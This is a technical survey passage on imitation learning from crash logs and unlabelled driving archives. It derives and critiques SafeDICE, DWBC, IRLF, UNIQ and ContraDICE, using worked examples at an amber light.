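Recent work keeps the change of variables from rewards to Q-functions and focuses on the regulariser. *RIZE* (2025) builds on IQ-Learn's implicit reward and squared penalty but makes the regularisation adaptive. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives the penalty a statistical justification it previously lacked. For adversarial imitation with a regularised reward, it proves an error bound that shrinks as $1/N$ in the number of samples $N$, even when the expert acts randomly. An earlier analysis of imitation from random experts has a worst-case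 term that shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{N}$. The new bound applies to the regularised objective, so it does not contradict known limits on how fast ordinary imitation can learn.

The other development chooses a reward without using a regulariser. GLADIUS, which Kang and colleagues proposed in 2025, assumes that the reward of one action in every state, the anchor, is known. The demonstrations determine the differences between Q-values within a state, and the soft Bellman equation for the anchor determines their level. In the two-state example, suppose the rewards of $b$ in $s_0$ and of the second action in $s_1$ are known to be 1 and 0. Both actions end the episode, so these are also their Q-values. Odds of 73 to 27 mean that the two Q-values in each state differ by 1, which gives 2 for $a$ and 1 for the first action in $s_1$. The reward of 0.82 for $a$ then follows without a penalty.

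GLADIUS also trains a second network to predict the average soft value of the next state, which removes the bias from squaring single samples. However, somebody has to supply the anchor rewards. An economist can often set the reward for "buy nothing" to zero, but it is hard to name a driving action whose reward is known in every traffic situation.

IQ-Learn itself is still used as a standard tool. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) chose it as the representative method for learning a reward from expert trajectories, citing the instability of training a reward model and a policy against each other.

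## Subtracting bad behaviour from unlabelled data and imitating the rest

Inverse soft Q-learning needs good trajectories, which the manufacturer lacks. SafeDICE (Jang et al.) instead uses the crash logs and the unlabelled archive.

### The case for treating the archive as a mixture

If the unlabelled data are a mixture, $d_U = (1-\eta)\,d_G + \eta\,d_N$, then the good part follows by rearranging:

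$$d_G = \frac{d_U - \eta\, d_N}{1-\eta}.$$

For example, an amber light is a single state in which a driver can brake, coast or accelerate. Bad drivers choose these actions with frequencies $d_N = (0.1, 0, 0.9)$ and good drivers with $d_G = (0.7, 0.3, 0)$. If a third of the archive is bad driving and the rest is good, the frequencies in the archive are $d_U = (0.5, 0.2, 0.3)$. Subtracting a third of $d_N$ from $d_U$ leaves $(0.467, 0.2, 0)$, and dividing by two thirds recovers $d_G = (0.7, 0.3, 0)$ exactly, without any logs labelled as good.

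Any archive is a mixture of bad logs and other logs, so the equation is not very restrictive. If many of the other drivers are mediocre, $d_G$ describes mediocre and good driving together, and the learner imitates both. The manufacturer does have to assume that the crash logs are a fair sample of the bad driving in the archive.

Subtraction also works well when good and bad drivers share a behaviour. Bad drivers brake at amber 10% of the time, so a method that penalised everything in the crash logs would discourage braking. Subtraction removes only the bad drivers' share of the braking, 0.033 out of 0.5.

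A more direct approach would be to stay close to the archive while moving as far as possible from the crash logs. The usual measure of difference between two occupancies is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $D_{KL}(d\,\|\,d_N) = \sum_{s,a} d \log(d/d_N)$. Jang and colleagues reject this approach because the divergence has no upper limit. Coasting never occurs in the crash logs, so a policy that coasts one time in a thousand is infinitely far from $d_N$, and so is one that always coasts. Staying close to the archive can't offset this, because a policy that always coasts has a divergence of only $\log(1/0.2) = 1.61$ from $d_U$. Using estimated frequencies, which are rarely exactly zero, doesn't help much. If the learner estimates that bad drivers coast one time in a million, a policy that always coasts has a divergence of 13.8 from $d_N$, which mostly reflects how small that estimate happened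 to be. Matching the remainder $d_G$ avoids the problem because it minimises a divergence, which can't fall below zero.

### From DemoDICE to SafeDICE

SafeDICE adapts an earlier method for archives that come with a few good trajectories. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2022), in *DemoDICE*, start from the observation that expert trajectories cover only a small part of the possible states and actions, which makes offline methods that use nothing else unstable. DICE stands for distribution correction estimation: the learner estimates how much to raise or lower the frequency of each recorded state-action pair. *CEIL* (2023), a later imitation paper, gives the quantity that DemoDICE minimises as

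$$D_{KL}(d^\pi\,\|\,d_G) + \beta\, D_{KL}(d^\pi\,\|\,d_U),$$

where the second term keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour. Training has three stages, which *Semi-Supervised Cross-Domain Imitation Learning* (2026) sets out: a classifier supplies a reward, a value network learns from the reward, and weighted cloning produces the policy. Unlike GAIL, DemoDICE needs no two networks working against each other, because its training problem reduces to a convex minimisation.

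SafeDICE keeps the three stages, replaces $d_G$ with the subtraction formula and drops the second term. For the derivation, suppose that the learner knows $\eta$. It looks for the occupancy closest to the remainder,

$$\max_{d \ge 0}\; -D_{KL}\left(d\,\Big\|\,\frac{d_U-\eta\, d_N}{1-\eta}\right),$$

among those that some policy could produce. These are the occupancies that satisfy the Bellman flow constraint in every state $s$:

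$$\sum_a d(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,p_0(s) + \gamma\sum_{\bar s,\bar a} T(s\mid\bar s,\bar a)\, d(\bar s,\bar a).$$

The left side counts visits to the state. The right side counts the episodes that start there and the arrivals from elsewhere.

**The Lagrangian.** Give each state's constraint a multiplier $\nu(s)$ and add the constraints to the objective. Collecting the terms that contain $d$ gives

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\nu(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{d}\left[\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu(s')] - \nu(s) - \log\frac{(1-\eta)\,d(s,a)}{d_U(s,a)-\eta\, d_N(s,a)}\right].$$

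**Moving to recorded data.** The second average runs over $d$, the behaviour of a policy that the learner cannot try out. Define the correction $w = d/d_U$. Multiplying and dividing by $d_U$ inside the logarithm splits it into $-\log w$ and a reward,

$$r(s,a) = \log\frac{d_U(s,a)-\eta\, d_N(s,a)}{(1-\eta)\,d_U(s,a)},$$

which equals $\log(d_G/d_U)$ when the mixture equation holds. It is positive for actions that are more common among good drivers than in the archive as a whole. An average over $d$ is the same as an average over $d_U$ with weights $w$, so the objective becomes

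$$L(w,\nu) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\nu(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{d_U}\big[w\,(A_\nu - \log w)\big], \qquad A_\nu = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[\nu(s')] - \nu(s).$$

Here $\nu$ acts as a value function and $A_\nu$ as an advantage.

**The reward from a classifier.** A classifier $c$ that separates crash logs from unlabelled logs gives $d_N/d_U = c/(1-c)$. Substituting this into the reward yields

$$r = \log\frac{1-(1+\eta)\,c}{(1-\eta)(1-c)}.$$

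**Solving for the weights.** Because the problem is convex, the learner may maximise over $w$ first. Setting the derivative of $w(A_\nu-\log w)$ to zero gives $w = \exp(A_\nu - 1)$. At that point $A_\nu - \log w = 1$, so the whole product reduces to $w$, and one minimisation remains:

$$\min_\nu\; (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\nu(s)] + \mathbb{E}_{d_U}\big[\exp(A_\nu(s,a)-1)\big].$$

This is convex in $\nu$, because $A_\nu$ changes linearly with $\nu$ and the exponential is convex. As with IQ-Learn, the guarantee applies to a table of values, not to a neural network.

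**Cloning.** The policy minimises $-\mathbb{E}_{d_U}[w\log\pi(a\mid s)]$, which is weighted behavioural cloning on the archive.

At the amber light, the weights are 1.4 for braking, 1.5 for coasting and 0 for accelerating. Multiplying them by the recorded frequencies gives $(0.7, 0.3, 0)$ again.

### What the value function adds

In this example, a learner could have computed the weights without $\nu$, as $d_G/d_U$. The same is true with many states, as long as the density ratios are exact. Both $d_U$ and $d_N$ satisfy the flow constraint, which is linear, so the remainder satisfies it too. The closest valid occupancy is then the remainder itself, so the minimisation leaves it unchanged.

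The value function matters because a classifier makes errors. Suppose the classifier wrongly gives a high reward to pulling out at a junction, but the logged behaviour that follows is mostly typical of crashes. Those later steps get low rewards, so the state after pulling out has a low value, and the weight on pulling out falls. Performance on one simulated robot got worse when Jang and colleagues removed the constraint.

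Random outcomes bias $A_\nu$, much as they bias IQ-Learn's penalty. *DexDICE* (Seo, Shyn and colleagues, 2026) follows the same derivation to learn from separate safe and high-performing trajectories, and it uses the value of the one recorded next state instead of the average. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state of value 0 or a state of value 2, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The correct factor in the weight is $e^{0.9} = 2.46$, but averaging over single samples gives $(1 + e^{1.8})/2 = 3.52$. An action with uncertain results therefore gets more weight than one with predictable results and the same average value, which is awkward in a method meant for safety.

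The exponential also makes training unstable. The SafeDICE code therefore replaces $\mathbb{E}_{d_U}[\exp(A_\nu-1)]$ with $\log\mathbb{E}_{d_U}[\exp A_\nu]$ and rescales the weights so that they average one, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

### Choosing the bad share

The derivation assumed a known $\eta$, and the manufacturer doesn't know how much of its archive is bad driving. Jang and colleagues set

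$$\hat\eta = \min_{(s,a)} \frac{d_U(s,a)}{d_N(s,a)}.$$

This is the largest share that the learner can subtract without making any frequency negative. A larger share would also put a negative number inside the logarithm of the reward. In the amber-light example, the ratios are 5 for braking, infinity for coasting and 1/3 for accelerating. The minimum, 1/3, is the correct share. The implementation subtracts a further 0.00001 so that the reward of the worst action, accelerating, stays finite, at about −10.

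The rule is exact here because good drivers never accelerate at amber. Suppose instead that they accelerate one time in ten, with $d_G = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1)$. The archive becomes $d_U = (0.433, 0.2, 0.367)$, and the smallest ratio is $0.367/0.9 = 0.41$. Subtracting that share gives an estimate of $(0.66, 0.34, 0)$, so the learned policy never accelerates. The total variation distance between the estimate and $d_G$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.1.

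Jang and colleagues state a bound on this error. If the smallest value of $d_G/d_N$ is at most $\epsilon$, the total variation distance between the true and the estimated $d_G$ is at most $\epsilon/(1+\epsilon)$. In the example, $\epsilon = 0.1/0.9 \approx 0.111$, so the bound is 0.1, which equals the error found.

That match is a coincidence, because the published proof contains a sign error. Write $m$ for the smallest value of $d_G/d_N$. Then $\hat\eta = \eta + (1-\eta)m$, and so $1-\hat\eta = (1-\eta)(1-m)$, where the proof has $(1-\eta)(1+m)$. With the sign corrected, the distance is

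$$\frac{m}{1-m}\,D_{TV}(d_G, d_N).$$

Since $d_G$ is at least $m\,d_N$ everywhere, $D_{TV}(d_G,d_N)$ is at most $1-m$, and the error is at most $m$. The correct bound is therefore $\epsilon$. If the good drivers behaved as before but the bad drivers always accelerated, so that $d_N = (0,0,1)$, the error would be 0.1, above the published bound of 0.091. The difference is negligible when $\epsilon$ is small, and the main conclusion still holds that the rule works well if bad drivers often do something that good drivers almost never do.

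No amount of data would remove the error in the second case. An archive in which a third of the driving is bad and good drivers accelerate 10% of the time looks exactly like one in which 41% is bad and good drivers never accelerate. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) describe the general problem in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* (this is Saurabh Garg, not the Garg of IQ-Learn). One can always count part of the labelled kind of data as belonging to the other component, which gives a smaller share that fits the data equally well. The standard solution is to assume irreducibility, which here means that $d_G$ does not itself contain a portion of $d_N$. SafeDICE's rule amounts to the same assumption. Even under irreducibility, an estimate of the share can converge arbitrarily slowly in the worst case. *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio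 model* (2025) notes that most work on such data takes the share as known.

### Positive-unlabelled learning

The idea behind positive-unlabelled learning is to apply the same subtraction to a classifier's training loss instead of to the occupancy. It deals with data where some examples of one kind are labelled and everything else is unlabelled. Garg, Wu and colleagues give the example of medical records, where a note may record a diagnosis, but a missing diagnosis does not mean that the patient is healthy.

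A classifier that treats every unmarked example as negative learns something false about the unmarked positives. Let $d_L$ be the occupancy of the labelled kind, and $\rho$ its share of the unlabelled data. The loss on the true negatives is not directly available, but it is what remains of the unlabelled loss after subtracting the positives' part. The corrected training objective is

$$\min_c\; \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{d_L}[-\log c] + \mathbb{E}_{d_U}[-\log(1-c)] - \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{d_L}[-\log(1-c)].$$

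Its minimiser is $c^* = \rho\, d_L/d_U$, the probability that an unlabelled example with those features belongs to the labelled kind.

Because of the last term, a large network that memorises the labelled examples can push $c$ toward 1 on them and make the loss fall without limit. A common fix is to keep the estimated loss on negatives from going below zero. Garg, Wu and colleagues instead discard the unlabelled examples that look most like positives in each round of training, in proportion to the estimated share of positives.

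### Discriminator-weighted cloning and its reversal

*Discriminator-Weighted Offline Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Xu, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) uses this classifier to find good behaviour in an archive. In its method, DWBC, the labelled data are good, so $\rho$ is the good share. The classifier's output sets the cloning weights without a value function. An unlabelled step gets weight $1/(1-c)$, with $c$ restricted to between 0.1 and 0.9, so the weights range from 1.1 to 10. This formula comes from training the policy partly to make the classifier's task harder, which is meant to make the classifier more robust.

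The classifier also receives $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the policy's log-probability for the recorded action. This helps when the labelled and unlabelled data cover different situations. If the good logs all came from motorways, a classifier given only states and actions might score good driving in town too low. If the policy already predicts expert actions well, its log-probability gives the classifier more evidence of whether an action is good.

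Xu and colleagues tested DWBC on 36 simulated robot datasets, and it beat the other methods on 27. In one test with Hopper, a one-legged robot, the learner had one labelled expert trajectory, and nine more were hidden among 1,000 random ones. On a scale where 100 is expert performance, DWBC scored 86.7, DemoDICE 38.4 and cloning the labelled trajectory 24.2. On a Hopper dataset of mixed quality, DWBC scored 73.0 and DemoDICE 1.5. Xu and colleagues blame DemoDICE's low scores on its second term, which keeps the policy close to a mostly poor dataset. *Offline Imitation Learning with Suboptimal Demonstrations via Relaxed Distribution Matching* makes the same criticism of such constraints. DWBC doesn't always benefit from the extra data. On a door-opening task with 70 labelled expert trajectories, cloning these alone scored 31.0 and DWBC scored 5.2.

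To compare DWBC with SafeDICE, Jang and colleagues turned it round. The crash logs become the labelled kind, $\rho$ becomes the bad share $\eta$, and each unlabelled step gets weight $1-c$. With an ideal classifier,

$$1-c^* = 1-\eta\,\frac{d_N}{d_U} = (1-\eta)\,\frac{d_G}{d_U}.$$

These are SafeDICE's weights up to a constant, which doesn't affect cloning, so in theory the two methods agree whenever they use the same bad share. In practice, SafeDICE sets the share with its minimum rule and corrects classifier errors with the value function, while reversed DWBC needs someone to choose the share.

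The choice matters a good deal at the amber light, with the original $d_G$ and a true bad share of 1/3:

| Policy | Brake | Coast | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cloning | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Weight $1-c$, assumed share 0.1 | 54% | 22% | 23% |
| Weight $1-c$, ordinary classifier | 60% | 29% | 11% |
| Weight $1-c$, assumed share 1/3 | 70% | 30% | 0% |

Assuming a share of 0.1 gives worse results than using an ordinary classifier with no correction. Assuming 0.6 would be even worse, because the estimated loss on good examples of acceleration would be negative and the training loss would have no minimum.

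Jang and colleagues found reversed DWBC very sensitive to this setting on a simulated walking robot. They object that tuning it requires trying out policies in the real environment. *A Simple Solution for Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples* (2023), however, reports that a related method's results hardly changed with the assumed share. That method uses the corrected classifier only to pick out steps that are clearly not expert behaviour, then trains a second classifier on them. A wrong share probably affects this method less because the first classifier only has to get the extreme cases right.

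### Why the minimum is fragile

SafeDICE avoids tuning, but its rule takes the smallest of a very large number of estimated ratios. The code computes $1/c - 1$ for the steps in the unlabelled data and keeps the lowest value. If the estimates err in both directions, the lowest value will be an underestimate.

At the amber light with the original $d_G$, the correct classifier output for accelerating is 0.75, which gives $\hat\eta = 1/3$. If the archive contains thousands of such steps and the classifier outputs 0.95 for just one, the minimum falls to 0.053. Subtracting so little leaves $(0.52, 0.21, 0.27)$. The policy then accelerates 27% of the time, compared with 30% for plain cloning, so one overconfident output undoes almost all of the subtraction even when every other output is correct.

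This error makes $\hat\eta$ too small, whereas the error from shared behaviour makes it too large. The two could cancel, but nothing in the method ensures that they do. SafeDICE penalises sharp changes in the classifier's output to keep a flexible classifier from separating the two datasets almost perfectly. The estimated bad share therefore depends partly on the penalty strength chosen.

Garg, Wu and colleagues estimate $\eta$ more robustly by using groups of examples. Their method scores held-out data with a classifier, then divides the share of unlabelled examples above a threshold by the share of labelled ones. Suppose there are 100 held-out steps from crash logs and 10,000 from the archive. One threshold might leave 60 and 2,000 steps above it, for a ratio of $0.2/0.6 = 0.33$. A stricter one might leave 1 and 10, for a ratio of 0.1. Taking the smallest ratio would give 0.1, but their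 method adds a margin for sampling error to each ratio before comparing them. At 90% confidence the margins are about 0.25 and 15, so the method chooses 0.33.

If there is a threshold above which only the labelled kind remains, the error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. This guarantee requires independent samples, but consecutive steps of a drive are far from independent.

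Seo and colleagues avoid estimating the share, which they call "notoriously hard to identify". Under the mixture equation, $d_N/d_G$ rises whenever $d_N/d_U$ rises, so a learner that only has to rank steps from safe to unsafe doesn't need $\eta$. DexDICE accepts a step that scores above a cutoff that about 99% of the steps in labelled safe trajectories pass. Setting this cutoff requires labelled safe trajectories, which the manufacturer doesn't have.

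Labelled examples of good behaviour would remove the need for $\eta$ in SafeDICE's weights too, because a classifier could estimate $d_G/d_U$ directly. In *Density-Ratio Weighted Behavioral Cloning*, Pandian and Baheri (2025) estimate this ratio for whole trajectories, using a small set verified as clean, and cap each weight at 2. The true ratio cannot exceed $1/(1-\eta)$, so the cap leaves correct weights unchanged if at most half of the archive is bad. With this method, an overconfident classifier output distorts the weight of one trajectory, whereas in SafeDICE it can change $\hat\eta$ and therefore the weight of every step in the archive.

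## Moving away from bad behaviour with inverse Q-learning

SafeDICE uses the crash logs to identify which part of the archive to imitate. Other methods train a policy to behave as differently from the crash logs as possible. Jang and colleagues rejected the simplest version, which maximises the KL divergence from the bad data, because that divergence has no upper limit. Hoang, Mai and Varakantham have since tried two alternatives, UNIQ, which measures the distance differently, and ContraDICE, which also trains the policy towards good trajectories. Both develop an idea from 2016.

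### Inverse reinforcement learning from failure

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) addresses the problem that many rewards explain the same successful behaviour. Failed demonstrations can rule some of them out, so the paper's method, IRLF, needs both successful and failed trajectories, $D_G$ and $D_N$. IRLF also needs a model of the environment, because it replans after every change to the reward.

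The reward is a weighted sum of features, such as whether the car is above the speed limit. Let $\mu_k(\pi)$ be the expected total of feature $k$ along a trajectory of policy $\pi$, and let $\mu_k^G$ and $\mu_k^N$ be the averages in the successful and failed demonstrations. Ordinary maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning picks the most random policy with $\mu_k(\pi) = \mu_k^G$ for every feature. IRLF adds an auxiliary variable $\theta_k$ for each feature:

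$$\max_{\pi,\theta}\; H(\pi) + \sum_k \theta_k\big(\mu_k(\pi)-\mu_k^N\big) - \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_k\theta_k^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu_k(\pi)=\mu_k^G .$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\theta_k$ to zero gives $\theta_k = (\mu_k(\pi)-\mu_k^N)/\lambda$. Substituting this back leaves

$$\max_\pi\; H(\pi) + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\sum_k\big(\mu_k(\pi)-\mu_k^N\big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mu_k(\pi)=\mu_k^G .$$

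The policy should match the successes and otherwise be as random, and as far from the failures, as it can.

The same $\theta_k$ is the weight that the failures add to the reward for feature $k$. Suppose failed drives spend 30 seconds above the speed limit, the current policy spends 10, and $\lambda = 20$. The weight is −1, so the next policy speeds less. If it speeds for 5 seconds, the weight becomes −1.25. The weight grows in magnitude as the policy moves away from the failures, and Shiarlis and colleagues found that training could oscillate. They start with a large $\lambda$, so that the failures barely affect the reward, and gradually lower it.

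If the successful and failed demonstrations begin in the same states and use the same features, the constraint of matching the successes fixes every $\mu_k(\pi)$ and makes the squared distance constant. The failures then cannot change the optimal behaviour from those starting states, but they can still speed up training or affect what the policy does in states that the demonstrations never reached.

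The experiments fit this reading fairly well. In a simulated grid, a robot had to reach a target without hitting a moving obstacle. IRLF learned faster than the ordinary method and did better from new starting positions. It kept its advantage when the number of starting positions with successful demonstrations rose from 5 to 2,000. IRLF's learned reward dipped around the obstacle, while the ordinary method's was flat there. IRLF also worked with failed runs that headed for the target before colliding, because the constraint prioritises the successes.

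Another test used 47 recordings of an expert steering a telepresence robot around people, plus 59 deliberately rude runs made in a simulator for safety. IRLF again imitated the expert better. The two methods performed about equally on the measure of rudeness, so imitating good behaviour was enough to avoid rude behaviour. Because the true rewards were unknown, the test scored both methods with rewards that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning had fitted to the recordings.

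*Avoidance Learning Using Observational Reinforcement Learning* (2019) dropped the successful demonstrations. Its agent maximises a known reward while keeping the states it visits as different as possible from those visited by a bad demonstrator. The manufacturer has no such reward, so it would need a method that supplies one.

### UNIQ: one objective for policy and reward

UNIQ begins with the maximum-entropy problem behind IQ-Learn, puts the bad occupancy in place of the good one, and reverses the search over rewards:

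$$\min_\pi\min_r\; \mathbb{E}_{d_N}[r(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}[r(s,a)] - H(\pi) + \psi(r).$$

IQ-Learn is adversarial because it trains the reward to maximise a quantity that the policy is trained to minimise. UNIQ trains both to minimise the same quantity, and Hoang and colleagues call the problem cooperative. Training lowers the reward for what the crash drivers do and raises it for what the policy does, while the policy learns to earn high rewards.

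To see where this leads, hold the policy fixed and minimise over the reward. By the definition of the convex conjugate, the result is $-\psi^*(d^\pi-d_N) - H(\pi)$, so the whole problem is equivalent to

$$\max_\pi\; \psi^*(d^\pi-d_N) + H(\pi).$$

The policy maximises its distance from the bad data plus its entropy. (The 2024 preprint has a minus sign before the entropy because of a slip in the proof.) With the penalty $\psi(r) = \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)^2$, the distance is $\frac{1}{2\lambda}\sum_{s,a}(d^\pi-d_N)^2$. The objective is then IRLF's, with one feature for each state-action pair and no successes to match. This distance cannot exceed $1/\lambda$, which also answers Jang and colleagues' objection.

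A drawback is that there may be several best policies. For example, if half of the crash drivers went left at a fork and half went right, the objective with $\lambda = 1/4$ has two equally good solutions, turning left 98% of the time and turning right 98% of the time. An even split is worse than either. The data give no reason to prefer one solution over the other, so which one the learner finds depends on where training starts.

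### From rewards to Q-functions

As in IQ-Learn, substituting $r = \mathcal{T}^\pi Q$ makes the terms for the policy's own behaviour collapse to the soft value of the starting state. The policy then drops out too, leaving

$$\min_Q\; \mathcal{F}(Q) = \mathbb{E}_{d_N}[r_Q(s,a)] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V(s_0)] + \psi(r_Q),$$

where $r_Q$, $V$ and the softmax policy are defined as in IQ-Learn.

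The proof in the preprint holds $Q$ fixed and varies the policy. A policy with a higher soft value $V^\pi$ lowers the first two terms of the objective. It also lowers the implied reward, so the proposition assumes that $\psi$ is non-decreasing to ensure that the penalty does not rise when the reward falls. (The appendix says "non-increasing", which contradicts the main text and would break the argument.) The softmax policy gives the highest soft value in every state, so it is the best choice.

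Reversing the objective makes the problem non-convex. The soft value is convex in $Q$ and enters the first two terms with a minus sign, so their sum is concave. IQ-Learn maximises such a function, which has a single maximum. UNIQ minimises it with a penalty added, and Hoang and colleagues state that the result is neither convex nor concave. The two solutions at the fork are an example of this.

### What remains without the penalty

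The telescoping identity from IQ-Learn applies to the crash drivers' occupancy as well, provided that $p_0$ describes where their drives begin:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_N}[r_Q(s,a)] - (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[V(s_0)] = \mathbb{E}_{d_N}[\log\pi(a\mid s)].$$

IQ-Learn without its penalty is cloning. UNIQ without its penalty is cloning in reverse, since it minimises the log-likelihood of the bad actions.

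That objective has no minimum, and it hardly distinguishes good policies from terrible ones. At the amber light, the crash drivers brake 10% of the time and accelerate 90% of the time. A policy that picks each of the three actions equally often scores −1.10. A policy that accelerates almost every time and brakes with a probability of one in a trillion scores about −2.8, which counts as better, and its score can fall without limit if it brakes even less often. A policy can therefore score well by avoiding one thing that the crash drivers sometimes do, even if it copies their most dangerous habit.

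Hoang and colleagues tried directly minimising the log-likelihood of bad actions, using only the bad data. This performed inconsistently, as did a version of UNIQ trained without the archive.

### Which penalty the theory allows

The preprint sets $\psi(t) = t - t^2$ for each implied reward $t$ and attributes this to IQ-Learn. In IQ-Learn, $t - t^2$ combines the reward term with the squared penalty, and the learner maximises it, but UNIQ adds it to an objective that the learner minimises. The theory requires a convex function, but this one is concave and increases only up to $t = 1/2$. Adding a constant $c$ to every Q-value raises every implied reward by $(1-\gamma)c$, so as $c$ grows, the $-t^2$ term lowers the objective without limit. The reported training runs settled, so the code presumably uses a different sign.

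Reversing the sign gives $t^2 - t$, which is convex but still decreases for $t < 1/2$. No convex, non-decreasing penalty can work, because it never grows as a reward falls toward minus infinity, so the learner can keep lowering the reward of a bad action without increasing the penalty. The distance $\psi^*(d^\pi-d_N)$ is then infinite whenever the policy does anything less often than the crash drivers, which is true of every policy that differs from theirs.

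The conclusion doesn't depend on the troublesome condition. If we hold the reward fixed instead of $Q$, the penalty is constant and the policy solves an ordinary maximum-entropy problem, whose solution is the softmax of the matching soft Q-function. Because rewards and soft Q-functions correspond one-to-one, the formula for $\mathcal{F}(Q)$ holds for any penalty $\psi$, including a squared penalty, which also keeps the objective from falling without limit.

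### Moving the average onto the archive

Because marked crashes are scarce, UNIQ rewrites the average over bad behaviour as a weighted average over the archive:

$$\mathbb{E}_{d_N}[r_Q(s,a)] = \mathbb{E}_{d_U}\Big[\frac{d_N(s,a)}{d_U(s,a)}\,r_Q(s,a)\Big].$$

It estimates the ratio with two classifiers, one for each dataset, although a single one would contain the same information.

Training does not use the crash logs after this step. Hoang and colleagues argue that the larger dataset makes the average more accurate. The gain depends on the share of bad logs in the archive, since only archive steps that resemble the crash logs get much weight. If 1% of 20,000 unlabelled logs are bad, the average comes mostly from 200 logs. That is four times as many as 50 marked crashes, though the archive is 400 times as large. If a kind of crash never occurs in the archive, the average leaves it out.

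The last step is to obtain a policy. In offline training the Q-values of unrecorded actions are unreliable, so UNIQ doesn't use the softmax policy directly. It clones the recorded actions with weight $\exp(Q(s,a)-V(s))$. The preprint says that this recovers the softmax policy exactly, which is true if the sum contains every action once. But the algorithm sums over the archive, where each action appears as often as drivers chose it. If $\mu(a\mid s)$ is the frequency of action $a$ among the recorded actions in state $s$, the cloned policy is

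$$\pi(a\mid s) \propto \mu(a\mid s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)\big).$$

An action that the Q-function ranks first can therefore still be rare in the final policy if few drivers chose it.

### Whether the quality of the archive matters

Hoang and colleagues claim that the outcome of training does not depend on the quality of the unlabelled data. *No Experts, No Problem*, the version they published in 2025, uses the more cautious phrase "unbiased and practical offline training" in its abstract. The claim holds for the reweighted average because, with exact ratios, this average equals the average over bad behaviour for any archive that includes that behaviour.

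The archive influences the result in other ways. Cloning brings in the recorded frequencies, as just described. The penalty does too, because UNIQ also averages it over the archive. With the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\mathbb{E}_{d_U}[r^2]$, the best reward for a fixed policy is

$$r(s,a) = \frac{d^\pi(s,a)-d_N(s,a)}{\lambda\, d_U(s,a)}.$$

Dividing by $d_U$ inflates the rewards of rarely recorded actions. The amber light shows how much this matters. For the crash drivers and good drivers of the SafeDICE example, a one-step decision with $\lambda = 4$ gives these policies for two archives that differ only in their bad share:

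| | Brake | Coast | Accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive with a bad share of 1/3 | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Softmax policy | 31% | 55% | 15% |
| Policy after cloning | 50% | 36% | 14% |
| Archive with a bad share of 4/5 | 22% | 6% | 72% |
| Softmax policy | 2% | 97% | 1% |
| Policy after cloning | 5% | 83% | 13% |

Every ratio in this calculation is exact, so estimation error doesn't affect the results. Coasting gets a higher reward in the second archive only because fewer recorded drivers coasted. Neither softmax policy resembles the good drivers, who mostly brake. UNIQ favours behaviour that distinguishes the learner from the crash drivers, and the crash drivers occasionally brake.

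UNIQ's results also depend on how many of the unlabelled trajectories are bad. On one simulated driving task, its average cost rose from 15.4 when half of them were bad to 53.1 when 16 out of 17 were.

### Crash logs that contain good driving

A ten-minute log that ends in a crash may contain only a few seconds of bad driving. Shiarlis and colleagues noted in 2016 that a failed trajectory may be wrong throughout or in only one respect. IRLF can use the successful trajectories to resolve this ambiguity. If successful and failed drives keep the same distance from the kerb, the constraint preserves that distance and the failures have little influence on it.

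UNIQ has no set of successful trajectories to learn from. Under its formula for the best reward, driving normally in a lane earns zero reward when the policy does it exactly as often as the crash drivers. If the policy does it slightly less often, the reward becomes negative, which discourages it further. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that bad trajectories can contain good actions and leave extracting them to future work.

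Later papers have tried to locate the failure within the trajectory. *TW-CRL* (2025) learns a reward from both successful and failed demonstrations, using timing within each one. It criticises IRLF for not fully analysing the pattern of failures. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) objects to pushing a policy away from every step of a failed trajectory equally, because this discards correct segments and adds noise to training. Its method, CHALIDE, pushes the policy away only where it detects that the trajectory has departed from a sound strategy. The result therefore depends on the detector, and a manufacturer without good logs would have little basis for defining a sound strategy.

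### ContraDICE: a pull and a weaker push

ContraDICE goes back to using good trajectories. Hoang and colleagues minimise

$$D_{KL}(d\,\|\,d_G) - \kappa\, D_{KL}(d\,\|\,d_N)$$

over occupancies that some policy could produce. The weight $\kappa \ge 0$, which the paper calls $\alpha$, sets the strength of the push. Writing out the logarithms shows why the objective can be convex even though it subtracts a divergence:

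$$(1-\kappa)\sum_{s,a} d\log d \;-\; \sum_{s,a} d\log d_G \;+\; \kappa\sum_{s,a} d\log d_N .$$

The last two sums are linear in $d$, and $d\log d$ is convex, so the whole expression is convex whenever $\kappa \le 1$. This argument relies on both divergences containing the term $d\log d$. With the $\chi^2$ divergence, the corresponding terms are $d^2/d_G$ and $\kappa\,d^2/d_N$, and their difference is convex only where $d_N \ge \kappa\, d_G$. This fails for exactly the actions that good drivers take and bad drivers avoid.

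In a one-step decision, setting the derivative to zero gives the solution

$$d \;\propto\; d_G^{\,1/(1-\kappa)}\; d_N^{\,-\kappa/(1-\kappa)} .$$

Suppose good drivers now brake, coast and accelerate at amber with frequencies 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and bad drivers do so with frequencies 0.2, 0.05 and 0.75. With $\kappa = 0$, the policy copies the good drivers. With $\kappa = 0.5$, it brakes and coasts about equally often and accelerates 0.4% of the time. With $\kappa = 0.9$, it coasts 99.6% of the time, because coasting has the highest ratio of good to bad frequency. Increasing $\kappa$ therefore first removes the bad action and then begins to distort the frequencies of the good ones.

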